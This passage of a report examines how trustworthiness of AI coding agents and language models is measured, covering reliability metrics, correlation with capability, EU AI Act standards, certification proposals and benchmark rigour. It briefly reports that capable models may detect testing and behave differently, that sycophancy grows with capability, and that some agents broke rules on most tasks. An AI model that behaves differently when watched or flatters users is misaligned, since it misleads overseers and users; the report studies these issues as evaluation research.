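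The total also omits safety. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.70 even though it broke at least one rule on 64% of the tasks. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out on purpose, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still get a high average. They treat safety as a separate requirement instead. Their reasoning is sound, but their safety score has the same weakness. They multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, and subtract the result from 1. An agent that commits the most serious kind of violation on 1% of its tasks therefore gets 0.99. A safety requirement would need a separate limit on the worst violations.

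Weighting the dimensions equally is also a choice, and other weights change the ranking. If consistency counted for half of the total and the other two dimensions for a quarter each, the agent in tenth place, with an accuracy of 27.6%, would overtake the one in ninth, with 49.9%. On robustness alone, the agent in seventh place would come first, although it completes only about half of its tasks.

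Rabanser and colleagues say that people should choose weights to suit the application, or drop a metric, and they don't claim that their own weights are correct. A company that generates code automatically wants the same request to give the same result, while someone looking for ideas would find that consistency useless. The separate scores are easier to standardise than the total, because the weights in the total depend on what the agent is for.

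### Do the scores add anything to accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy. For most of them, this is true only in part.

When accuracy is 50%, outcome consistency can take any value from 0 to 1, because an agent could succeed on half of the tasks every time or on every task half the time. The minimum rises as accuracy moves away from 50% in either direction, so very weak agents benefit as well as strong ones. If a is the agent's accuracy and p is its chance of success on a given task, outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, which can't be lower than (2a − 1)². An agent with 90% accuracy scores at least 0.64, and one with 99% at least 0.96. In the published table, the agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, the one with 50.3% has 0.55, and the one with 80.0% has 0.85.

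The robustness metrics divide accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under normal ones, which removes most of the direct effect of accuracy on the score. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% gets the same 0.9 as one that drops from 20% to 18%.

The Brier score has no such correction. Suppose two agents report 100% confidence on every task, and one succeeds on half of its tasks while the other succeeds on 80%. Their predictability scores are 0.5 and 0.8. This difference comes entirely from accuracy, since neither agent has shown any sign of knowing when it will fail.

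In the published scores for the 15 agents, the correlation with accuracy is about 0.31 for robustness, 0.54 for consistency and 0.93 for the Brier score. A correlation of 1 would mean that a score rises in perfect step with accuracy, and 0 that the two have no linear relationship. For the total reliability score, the correlation is about 0.92. Agents with 10 percentage points more accuracy have, on average, a total only about 0.026 higher, and roughly three quarters of that increase comes from the Brier score. Fifteen agents from three companies are a small sample, and the figures in the table are rounded, but neither is likely to explain the gap between 0.31 and 0.93.

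Ren, Basart and colleagues had already raised this problem for a much wider range of benchmarks in *Safetywashing* (2024). They argue that if a safety score rises with capability, developers can present an ordinary gain in capability as an improvement in safety. To find out how often safety scores rise this way, they combined each of 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a capability score. They then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their capability ranking. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

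About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge. For robustness, the correlation depended on the test. It was 65.5% for accuracy on AdvGLUE, which adds typos and rewordings to standard language questions. It was between −28.4% and −42.8% for resistance to three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), so more capable models tended to do slightly worse. Sycophancy, or repeating whatever answer the user prefers, got clearly worse with capability.

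The sharpest contrast was between two common measures of calibration, applied to the same models. The Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while a form of calibration error, which measures only the gap between confidence and success rate, had a correlation of 20.1%. Ren and colleagues explain that the Brier score combines calibration error with a second quantity that becomes small when a model is highly accurate. They consider the score suitable for comparing calibration methods on one model but highly misleading for comparing different models, which is how the reliability total uses it. Their models are now old and the exact percentages may have changed, but the arithmetic behind the Brier result still applies, and the 2026 scores show the same pattern.

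Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. They agree that this holds for a model that is always right, because it would be trivially consistent and could state complete confidence every time. But they argue that current agents are far from that point on realistic tasks, and that people will keep writing harder ones. In the blog post, they suggest that for unsupervised, high-stakes work, reliability would stop mattering separately only once accuracy reached 99.9% to 99.999%. Until then, two agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter to their users.

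Their data support this. Two of the agents have similar accuracies, 50.3% and 52.8%. The first scores 0.99 for robustness and 0.55 for outcome consistency, while the second scores 0.85 and 0.73. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, has a discrimination score of 0.54. If someone picked one task it had completed and one it had failed, it would have been more confident about the completed one 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer deciding which of its answers to check would get almost no help from its confidence, and couldn't tell this from its accuracy alone.

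The objection therefore rules out some of the scores, but not the practice of scoring properties separately. A total that moves almost in step with accuracy adds little information, whereas discrimination and robustness to rewording can separate agents that accuracy can't. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also publish its correlation with capability. The same requirement would suit reliability scores, since a buyer could then see which of the twelve scores add information beyond accuracy.

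## The case for judging the whole system where it is used

Separate scores describe how a model behaves in a test, but a team still has to decide whether that is good enough for its own work. Suppose 5% of the functions a code model writes are faulty, and a reviewer needs ten minutes per function to catch any fault. In a script that an analyst will run once, a fault that slips through takes her an hour to deal with. Skipping the review adds an average of three minutes of work per function (5% of 60) and saves ten, so she should skip it. In a payment system, the same fault might lead to 1,000 hours of work on repairs and refunds. Skipping the review there adds an average of 50 hours per function.

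In general, if a review takes r minutes and catches every fault, and an undetected fault costs L minutes, accepting code without review pays only when the model's error rate is below

r / L.

That limit is about 17% for the script and 0.017% for the payment system. The same model is fit for one use and unfit for the other, which is why people who hold the third view want to judge the whole system, not the model alone.

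A model with the same scores can also be more useful in one setting than in another. A model that looks for security holes might flag 90% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. In an old project where one function in ten is vulnerable, it would raise 135 alarms per 1,000 functions, and 90 of them would be real. In a well-kept project where one in a hundred is vulnerable, it would raise about 58 alarms, and only nine would be real. Developers on the second project may soon start ignoring it.

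Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, distinguish outputs, such as benchmark scores, from outcomes, the effects on people once a system is in use. They add that capable models increasingly detect when someone is testing them and may behave differently. A test before release also captures a single moment, while users and their requests keep changing.

### A definition without a metric

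The international standards organisations ISO and IEC define trustworthiness in their 2022 vocabulary, ISO/IEC TS 5723, as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* that the relevant characteristics depend on the system or service, the technology, data and processes behind it, and the sector.

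This definition can't yield a single metric because it doesn't specify whose expectations count. The developer who asked for the list function wants the numbers in order. Her company's security team wants code that an attacker can't exploit, and whoever maintains the program next year wants to understand it. These expectations can conflict, as when extra security checks make the code harder to read. The word "verifiable" excludes unsupported assurances, but a proof, a test report and a year of incident records could all count as verification.

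Other official documents also leave most of these choices open. They include NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations; the EU's AI Act, a binding law; and *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a list of properties from a European Defence Agency working group.

| Document | Properties | Metrics | Pass threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | Characteristics including accountability, accuracy, controllability, reliability, resilience, robustness, safety, security and transparency | None, as it is a vocabulary | None |
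| NIST framework | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; fair | Organisations choose their own | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, transparency and human oversight, plus duties on risk management, data, documentation and logging | Providers declare their accuracy metrics | An "appropriate" level, with no number |
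| European Defence Agency | 45 numbered properties, from accuracy to sovereignty | An entry for 31 of the 45, often only general guidance | None |

The defence list is the most useful on metrics. For availability it gives a formula, MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR), where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR the mean time to recovery. A system that averages 990 hours before failing and ten hours to recover scores 99%, but the list doesn't state whether 99% is enough. For accountability it only points to related research, and it gives no metric for 14 properties, including predictability, usability and causality.

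The documents also sort the same measurements differently. The defence list puts calibration under reliability, Raza and colleagues put it under transparency, and the agent study by Rabanser and colleagues puts it under predictability.

### How a European standard gains legal force

The AI Act's strictest rules, apart from its bans, depend on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists scoring exams, sorting job applications and assisting surgery among the high-risk uses. A system that uses a code model to mark a student's programming exam could therefore be covered by these rules, even though the same model normally wouldn't be if it only helped her practise. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines also treat several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person.

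The Act states its requirements in general terms, so a provider (roughly, the company that develops the system) needs a way to show that it has met them, and harmonised standards offer one. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes most of the steps, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* covers the Commission's review at the end.

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for standards that support particular articles of the law.
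2. Their joint committee on AI writes a draft. "Shall" marks a requirement in the text and "should" a recommendation.
3. An annex matches the standard's requirements to articles of the law, and consultants whom the Commission appoints check the match.
4. National standards bodies comment on the draft in an enquiry, and then vote on the final text.
5. The Commission reviews the finished standard. If it accurately reflects the law, the Commission has a reference to it printed in the Official Journal, the EU's official record.
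6. A provider that follows the standard can now claim a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start by assuming that it meets the articles the standard covers.

A standard gains its legal effect only when its reference is published in the Official Journal. The provider still has to comply with the law, but it no longer has to justify a method of its own in detail.

By early December 2026, only one standard for the AI Act had completed these steps. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline and then a later one, according to *AI Act*, a timeline from the European Parliament's research service. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional shortcut that skips the final vote if the enquiry is positive and leaves comments for the next version.

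The standard that has been approved is EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, the procedures by which a company controls its own work. Its reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, the Act's article on quality management. So a provider can now rely on a harmonised standard to show that it manages quality properly, but not to show that its system is accurate or robust.

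The rest are still in development. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and bias. For general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind many coding tools, the Commission had not requested standards by October 2026. Instead, it points providers to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

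The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the standards were late. Most of the Act's other rules were already due to apply by 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, so they will hold even if the standards are late again.

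If trustworthiness means meeting stakeholders' expectations, it matters who helps write the standards and whether outsiders can see how they do it. The European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, raised this with the Commission on 27 November (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Why a general standard leaves out the thresholds

Even when the remaining standards arrive, those that apply to every sector are unlikely to settle how well a system must perform. Bisconti and Galisai argue that they can't. A system that moderates a website may be acceptable even if it misses some harmful posts, but the same miss rate would be unacceptable in a tool that helps diagnose disease. A single limit would therefore be too strict for the website or too lax for the diagnostic tool.

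They would instead have a general standard define families of tests, such as tests of calibration or of performance under stress, and the evidence a provider has to keep. A separate profile for each sector would add numerical limits. A profile for hospital triage, for example, could set the minimum share of urgent cases that a system must catch, and require its confidence to stay calibrated across specified groups of patients. A railway profile could use the same tests with different limits. For code models, one profile might cover payment software and another internal scripts.

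A general standard has to define what it means for a second laboratory to confirm a result. Ordinary software usually gives the same output for the same input, so a laboratory can look for an exact match, but a code model may write a different function each time. Bisconti and Galisai would therefore look for "stability of measured properties under controlled variation" instead of identical outputs. A laboratory would fix the software versions and the random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices) and record a baseline. It would then vary the conditions in ways that reflect real use and report how much the scores changed.

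This works only if someone has defined in advance how much variation is acceptable. Suppose a provider declares a pass@1 of 80%, plus or minus 2 percentage points. Repeat runs at 79%, 81% and 80.5% would support the claim even if no two runs produced the same code, whereas a run at 74% would count against it. The evaluation still needs a minimum score, because a poor model can also produce stable results.

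### What researchers have measured

While the standards are unfinished, researchers could settle on their own measures of trustworthiness. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for such measures in papers from AIES and FAccT, two conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI. They found 241 papers from 2018 to 2025 that use the word "trustworthiness" and kept the 43 that define, measure or otherwise engage with it. Developers were the people doing the trusting in only four of the 43.

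Trustworthiness has seven broad meanings in the papers. Some treat it as transparency, others as proven reliability even if nobody can see how the system works. Others focus on fairness, audits and certificates, or the institutions around the system. Of the characteristics in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, transparency comes up most, in 21 papers, followed by accountability and explainability with 12. Robustness appears in four papers and reliability in three.

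Many of the papers also measure trust instead of trustworthiness, by recording how much people say they trust a system or how often they agree with its answers. Thirty-four of the 43 papers report no explicit verification or validation, meaning no objective check, in a test or in real use, that the system has the properties in question. Five of the other nine rely on surveys, which again record what people think.

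Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that research on trustworthiness is too technical and neglects the social setting. Their counts support this only in part, since robustness and reliability, both technical topics, are among the rarest in the 43 papers. Their search would also have missed work that measures calibration or robustness without using the word "trustworthiness". But the review shows that even researchers who use the word, including those most interested in how people use AI, rarely check what they claim to measure.

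### A proposal for independent certification

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want independent bodies to certify AI systems on evidence from real use. They draw on a well-known problem in economics, in which buyers who can't tell a good used car from a bad one won't pay extra for the good one, so sellers have little reason to offer it. Buyers of AI have the same problem, because careful and careless companies make the same claims. In a survey of 56 venture-capital investors that the paper cites, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

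The researchers rated ten instruments, including the AI Act, the NIST framework and a safety benchmark from the makers of HELM. They found that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves, and that only one, a Swiss consumer label, gives buyers a strong signal. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, but the first finding is easy to accept because most of the instruments exist to control risk.

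The proposed certification scheme would have to meet five requirements. It must produce comparable results, evaluate deployed systems as well as models, measure benefits as well as risks, be independent of the AI industry, and give buyers a signal they can act on. Certificates would come in tiers, as in LEED, the four-level rating system for green buildings. The lowest tier would rely on evidence that many companies already collect, such as test results and incident records, and higher tiers would require stronger evidence of good outcomes. For a coding assistant, that might mean showing that teams released fewer faults after adopting it.

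Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that the lowest tier needs little new measurement, in reply to the possible objection that companies lack the means to measure such outcomes. They also argue that certificates can guide buyers while legislators catch up, in reply to critics who might call this a job for the law. They are more concerned that buyers won't care, so they want certificates built into purchasing rules and insurance prices. Their precedent is SOC 2, an audit of how companies protect customer data, which became almost compulsory once large customers demanded it.

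SOC 2 shows that customer demand can make a certificate common, but not that certified companies perform better. Certifiers can also become too close to the industry they assess. The researchers acknowledge this danger and propose public oversight and regular checks on whether certifiers agree with one another. Their scheme has not yet been tried. A Connecticut law signed in June 2026 sets up a pilot programme for independent bodies that assess AI systems, which could provide some evidence.

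### Can good procedures hide a poor model?

A provider could keep perfect logs, document all its data and train its reviewers, and still sell a model whose code is faulty a fifth of the time. Papakonstantinou and colleagues favour judging the whole system, but they acknowledge that a product could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 (a standard for how organisations manage AI), pass the EU's assessment for high-risk systems and follow the NIST framework without measurably benefiting any user. Europe faces this problem today because the only harmonised standard with legal effect under the AI Act concerns procedures.

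Defenders can reply that procedures are meant to be only part of the evidence. The AI Act also requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and sector profiles could define "appropriate" numerically. This reply is fair in principle, but it depends on profiles that someone still has to write.

They can also propose to measure outcomes directly, by counting the faults that turn up in use. That would expose many poor models but not all, because outcomes depend on both the model and everything around it. In the earlier example, a team's model writes 20% faulty functions and its check misses one fault in ten, so 2.4% of accepted functions are faulty. A second team has a model that writes only 2.4% faulty functions, and accepts them all unchecked. Judged by outcomes alone, the two systems are equally good. But the first team depends on its reviewers, and if they left, its fault rate would rise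 to 20%.

A company buying only the model needs to know which of these two it is getting. Evidence about the whole system therefore has to include the model's own error rate, and probably some of the separate scores.

### Can anyone compare results from different settings?

If each result applies only to the setting where a system was tested, a buyer may be unable to compare two systems that nobody has tested in the same setting. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, offers a way to decide which comparisons are legitimate. Each system has an intended function and a trustworthiness profile, which is a documented set of requirements that define proper functioning in that use. Two systems count as the same at a given time if they have the same function and profile, and meet the profile to the same degree.

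In one of Ferrario's examples, two airports want to buy face-recognition systems from the same vendor. The two systems use the same underlying models and are equally accurate, but one is faster and costs much more. The authorities think speed is irrelevant when passengers are queueing anyway, so they regard the systems as the same and refuse to pay the premium. The vendor disagrees. On Ferrario's account, whether the systems are the same depends on whether speed is part of the profile, which the parties can check if somebody has written the profile down.

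The AI Act requires a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. But Ferrario finds no test in the Act for whether two systems in use at the same time count as the same system. He recommends precise, testable statements of purpose and standardised reports on trustworthiness, so that buyers can see when a comparison is valid.

This answers much of the objection. A school could compare two tools for marking programming exams, and it doesn't need to compare either with a payment system. The rule for updates is harder to apply. A system that changes its profile, or meets it to a different degree, counts as a new system unless its documentation allowed for the change. With code models that change every few months, evaluators could spend much of their time deciding whether old results still apply.

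Raza and colleagues try to make results comparable across all uses. Their framework gives every system the same eight-part profile, from capability to efficiency, and uses fixed cut-offs to convert each measurement into a band from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent). They set no default weights for combining the eight parts, because the right weights depend on the context. However, the right cut-offs also depend on the context. An agent automatically gets 0 for safety if its rate of unsafe actions is 20% or more. An agent with a rate of 19% avoids the automatic zero, though it may still score badly, and no bank would let it access customers' accounts. The framework makes reports easier to compare, but a buyer would still need limits suited to the intended use. Raza and colleagues have also not yet validated it in real deployments.

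### What would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about whether the model that is better in one setting is also better in others. Researchers could test this by scoring several code models in the laboratory, assigning them at random to teams with different tests, reviewers and products, and counting the faults in the code each team accepts. The table shows two invented results for models A and B.

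| Faulty functions per 1,000 accepted | Model A, strong tests | Model B, strong tests | Model A, weak tests | Model B, weak tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model wins everywhere | 2 | 4 | 20 | 40 |
| Winner depends on the setting | 2 | 4 | 40 | 20 |

In the first row, model A is better for both teams, although the team with weak tests gets ten times as many faults from either model. If most real results looked like this and laboratory scores predicted which model was better, buyers could choose a model by its scores. In the second row, the ranking reverses between teams, perhaps because model A makes many obvious mistakes that strong tests catch, while model B makes fewer but subtler ones. If such reversals were common, buyers would need results from settings like their own.

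A similar study could test the value of good procedures by comparing fault rates at providers that follow EN 18286 with those at similar providers that don't. If the rates were the same after allowing for other differences, following the standard would be weak evidence that a provider's product is trustworthy. The standard gained legal effect only in October 2026, so it is too early to know.

Neither study would determine how many faults are acceptable, and the people harmed by the faults would have good reason to want a say in setting that limit.

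## What makes a trustworthiness measurement rigorous

Checking code, scoring a model's separate properties and judging a whole system all rely on measurements. A measurement is good evidence only if it captures the property it is meant to measure, gives similar results when repeated, and covers enough tasks to support the comparisons people draw from it. The answers that evaluators grade against also have to be right, and a system that does nothing useful has to score badly. Well-known evaluations have failed on each of these points.

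### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property in its name. Without it, evaluators can grade every answer correctly and still reach a false conclusion. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

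About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a specific format. If a code model writes a correct function but puts a sentence of explanation before it, the grading software may reject the answer. The score then depends on both how well the model programs and how well it follows formatting instructions.

Psychologists have used two checks for construct validity since the 1950s, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies them to language models. Convergent validity requires different tests of the same property to give similar results. Discriminant validity requires those tests to agree with one another more than with tests of something else. If two robustness tests rank code models in opposite orders, they are probably not measuring a single property. The Brier score does poorly on the discriminant check when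 evaluators use it to compare agents, because it rises almost in step with accuracy. Passing both checks doesn't prove that tests measure the intended property, since tests can agree because of a shared flaw, such as using only short Python exercises.

### Two models that look interchangeable

Even a model that does well on generalisation, calibration and robustness can be a poor measuring instrument. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) trained two simple models to estimate temperature from other sensors' readings. Both used humidity, but their other inputs came from different chemical sensors. She trained them on data from one period and tested them on data from a later one.

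The two models' average errors were similar in both periods. The ranges they gave contained the true temperature about as often as they should, and adding random noise to the inputs increased their errors at a similar rate. The gap between their readings changed systematically with the true temperature, even though either model could replace the other by the usual standards.

This is possible because each check compares one model with the truth and averages over many readings, so it doesn't show where the errors fall. Suppose model A reads one degree too low on cold days and one degree too high on hot days, while model B does the opposite. Both are wrong by one degree every day, so their average errors are identical, and a range of the same width around each model's readings contains the truth equally often. If they are equally sensitive to noise, a noise test can't tell them apart. But B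 reads two degrees warmer than A on a cold day and two degrees cooler on a hot day. Someone who replaced A with B would conclude that winters had become milder and summers cooler.

Žliobaitė calls the missing property "measurement stability", which means that legitimate alternative versions of a model agree about the same observations. She concludes that without it, neither model's output counts as a measurement of temperature. Her conclusion seems too strict here, because anyone with a record of true temperatures could plot each model's errors against it and see which model was wrong.

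Trustworthiness has no such record. Nobody knows the true robustness of a set of code models, so evaluators often have to compare independently built tests to find a systematic error. The same problem arises when they use a language model as a judge, as Rabanser and colleagues did for safety. Two judges could agree with human graders equally often and still be biased towards different agents.

### Repeatability

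A coding agent's score varies between runs of the same test. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three openly available models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with two kinds of supporting software and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied at a temperature of zero. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and then pursued different solutions.

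An evaluator who runs each system only once can therefore mistake random variation for improvement. Some combinations had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs. With that much variation, two single runs of the same agent will differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that published gains of 2 to 3 points may be noise. If the evaluator averaged ten runs of each system, a gap of more than 2 points would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

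Reporting a score to more decimal places doesn't make the measurement more rigorous. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one set-up led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks, and by 0.300 on one task in the group. The software reported three decimals, but nobody had repeated the runs, so the lead might have disappeared on a second attempt.

Training is also partly random. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) trained image classification and forecasting models 100 times in each of 186 experiments, changing only the random seed. Models with good average performance were not reliably the most stable. They also cite an earlier comparison of two systems that find names in text, with published scores of 90.94% and 91.21%. When other researchers retrained both with many different seeds, the system with the lower published score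 did better. Variation between seeds matters most for claims that one training method beats another. A developer who uses a finished model deals with only one trained version, although the next release may be better or worse partly by luck.

### Sampling error

Repeating a test doesn't make up for having too few tasks. Suppose a model solves 106 of HumanEval's 164 tasks, or 64.6%. If the tasks are a random sample of the kind of task that interests the evaluator, the standard error of this pass rate is

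√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.646 × 0.354 / 164) ≈ 0.037,

where p is the pass rate and n the number of tasks. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, which is roughly 7 points here, so it runs from about 57% to 72%. If a standard required 70%, this result couldn't show whether the model met it.

Comparing two models is harder because both scores are uncertain. If a reader has only two totals near this level, the gap has to be about 10 points to be convincing, so a 2-point lead on a leaderboard of this size is almost no evidence that one model is better. A score of 64.6% is good evidence that a model is better than one with 50%, but not that it is better than one with 58%.

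Evaluators who have the results for each task can do better, because both models attempted the same tasks. Tasks that both models solve or both fail don't help decide which model is better. The table shows two invented cases in which model A solves 106 tasks and model B solves 98.

| | Solved only by A | Solved only by B | Gap in points | Approximate 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
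| Models succeed on mostly the same tasks | 9 | 1 | 4.9 | 1.2 to 8.6 |
| Models succeed on many different tasks | 28 | 20 | 4.9 | −3.4 to 13.1 |

In the first case, A is probably better. In the second, the interval includes zero, so the same gap could easily be chance. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a leaderboard publishes only totals.

Evaluators can also use power analysis to work out in advance how many tasks they need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 percentage points between models scoring near 65%, they would need about 9,000 tasks per model if each model attempted a different set. Giving both models the same tasks would usually reduce that number, but 164 would still be far too few.

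In current official guidance written for NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) ask evaluators to say which kind of accuracy they mean. Their paper, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The formula above suits generalised accuracy. For benchmark accuracy it gives an interval that is too wide, because the questions are fixed and only the variation between runs matters. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without good evidence that they differ on similar questions elsewhere.

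According to NIST's *New Report*, there is "no one-size-fits-all formula" for measuring performance, and evaluators should disclose their assumptions. The agency demonstrates a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. This method gives narrower intervals for generalised accuracy but requires more assumptions. It can also distinguish AI models that perform consistently across attempts from those that don't. The tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, but they were more consistent across attempts on questions about simple tables than on those about logical fallacies.

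None of these formulas corrects for a badly chosen sample. Even a narrow interval for HumanEval's hand-written tasks might not apply to the code a company needs.

### Correct reference answers

A wrong answer key shifts every score, and extra runs and tasks can't average out the error. Even HumanEval's reference solutions contained faults, and the airline tasks in τ-bench had far more serious problems. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) grades an agent by comparing the database at the end of a conversation with a goal state prepared in advance, so an agent that does its job properly fails if the goal state is wrong.

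An outside audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 tasks with results on the remaining 26. On the smaller set, accuracy was higher for all agents, and many also looked much better calibrated.

Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on each of 50 tasks and completes 45 of them correctly, so its confidence matches its success rate. If the answer key wrongly rejects ten of those 45 answers, the measured success rate drops to 70%, and the agent appears overconfident by 20 points. A key that accepts wrong answers would raise the measured rate and could make an overconfident agent look well calibrated.

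Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve on the 26 tasks. This makes sense for consistency, because an agent that gives the same correct answer five times is equally consistent whether the answer key marks them all right or all wrong. The comparison is limited because removing tasks also changes the mix, and the remaining tasks may be easier. Correcting the 24 tasks and regrading them would isolate the effect of the errors.

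A separate audit by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found a similar number of faulty tasks, 25 of the 50: nine conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The researchers looked for tasks that almost no agent passed and that more capable agents failed relatively often, then used language models to review the records and checked each task by hand. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents completed in all five runs from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies a share of only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Part of the increase comes from the search method, which started with tasks that agents failed, but the manual check makes it unlikely that the researchers simply discarded hard tasks.

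Such errors can be very simple. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case from τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench. A customer asks an agent to cancel two reservations and give the total cost of her other upcoming flights. The agent cancels the reservations and answers $708, since the other flights cost $402 and $306. The grading software marks this wrong because the answer key lists $1,628, which includes the cancelled reservations.

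### Comparison with a trivial baseline

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. The correct outcome for these tasks is an unchanged database, which an agent that does nothing also produces.

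Zhu and colleagues say that the idle agent outperforms the one built on GPT-4o. The gap is less than two tasks out of 50, so it doesn't show that either agent is better. But a score of 35% isn't evidence of skill at customer service, because an agent that does nothing can score about as high.

Readers could easily have missed this without the baseline. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists 14 evaluations on the 50 airline tasks, all with the same supporting software. At least seven scored below the idle agent's 38%, including GPT-5 at 30% and o3 at 20%. An agent can score below this baseline and still be useful, because it may fail some tasks by making a wrong change where an idle agent would pass, but solve others that an idle agent never could. Evaluators could see both effects by scoring the possible and impossible tasks separately.

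Trustworthiness metrics need the same comparison, since an agent that always fails gets a perfect score for outcome consistency.

Zhu and colleagues then assessed ten popular agent benchmarks. In seven of them, an agent could succeed without the skill the benchmark was meant to test, or fail despite having it. Seven of the ten had grading that could mark a failure as a success or the reverse, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, one of the ten, without completing any tasks.

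### How common these problems are

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the benchmarks, 78.2% defined the property they were testing, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

The review's own assessments were moderately repeatable. When two experts assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but disagreement between reviewers is unlikely to turn 16% into a majority. The review covers papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

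Code benchmarks have similar gaps. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 672 of them from 2014 to 2025. About 46% had no quality check, 66.1% relied on a single run, and 38.2% left out information needed to reproduce the results, such as the prompts. Practice is improving in at least one respect. The number of new benchmarks with manual checks rose from 84 in 2024 to 193 in 2025.

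### One shared test or full disclosure

People who accept all these requirements still disagree about how to enforce them. One option is to give every model the same test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, that offers common data, metrics and scoring. NIST withholds the data from developers so they can't train their models on the answers. Buyers can compare the results directly, and developers can't choose the test on which their model scores best.

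The other option is to let evaluators design their own tests, provided they disclose every choice. Bean and colleagues recommend publishing a completed checklist with each benchmark, including a reason for every item skipped. NIST (2026) presents TEVV-Athlon, a framework that organisations can customise because requirements and evaluation methods vary between applications.

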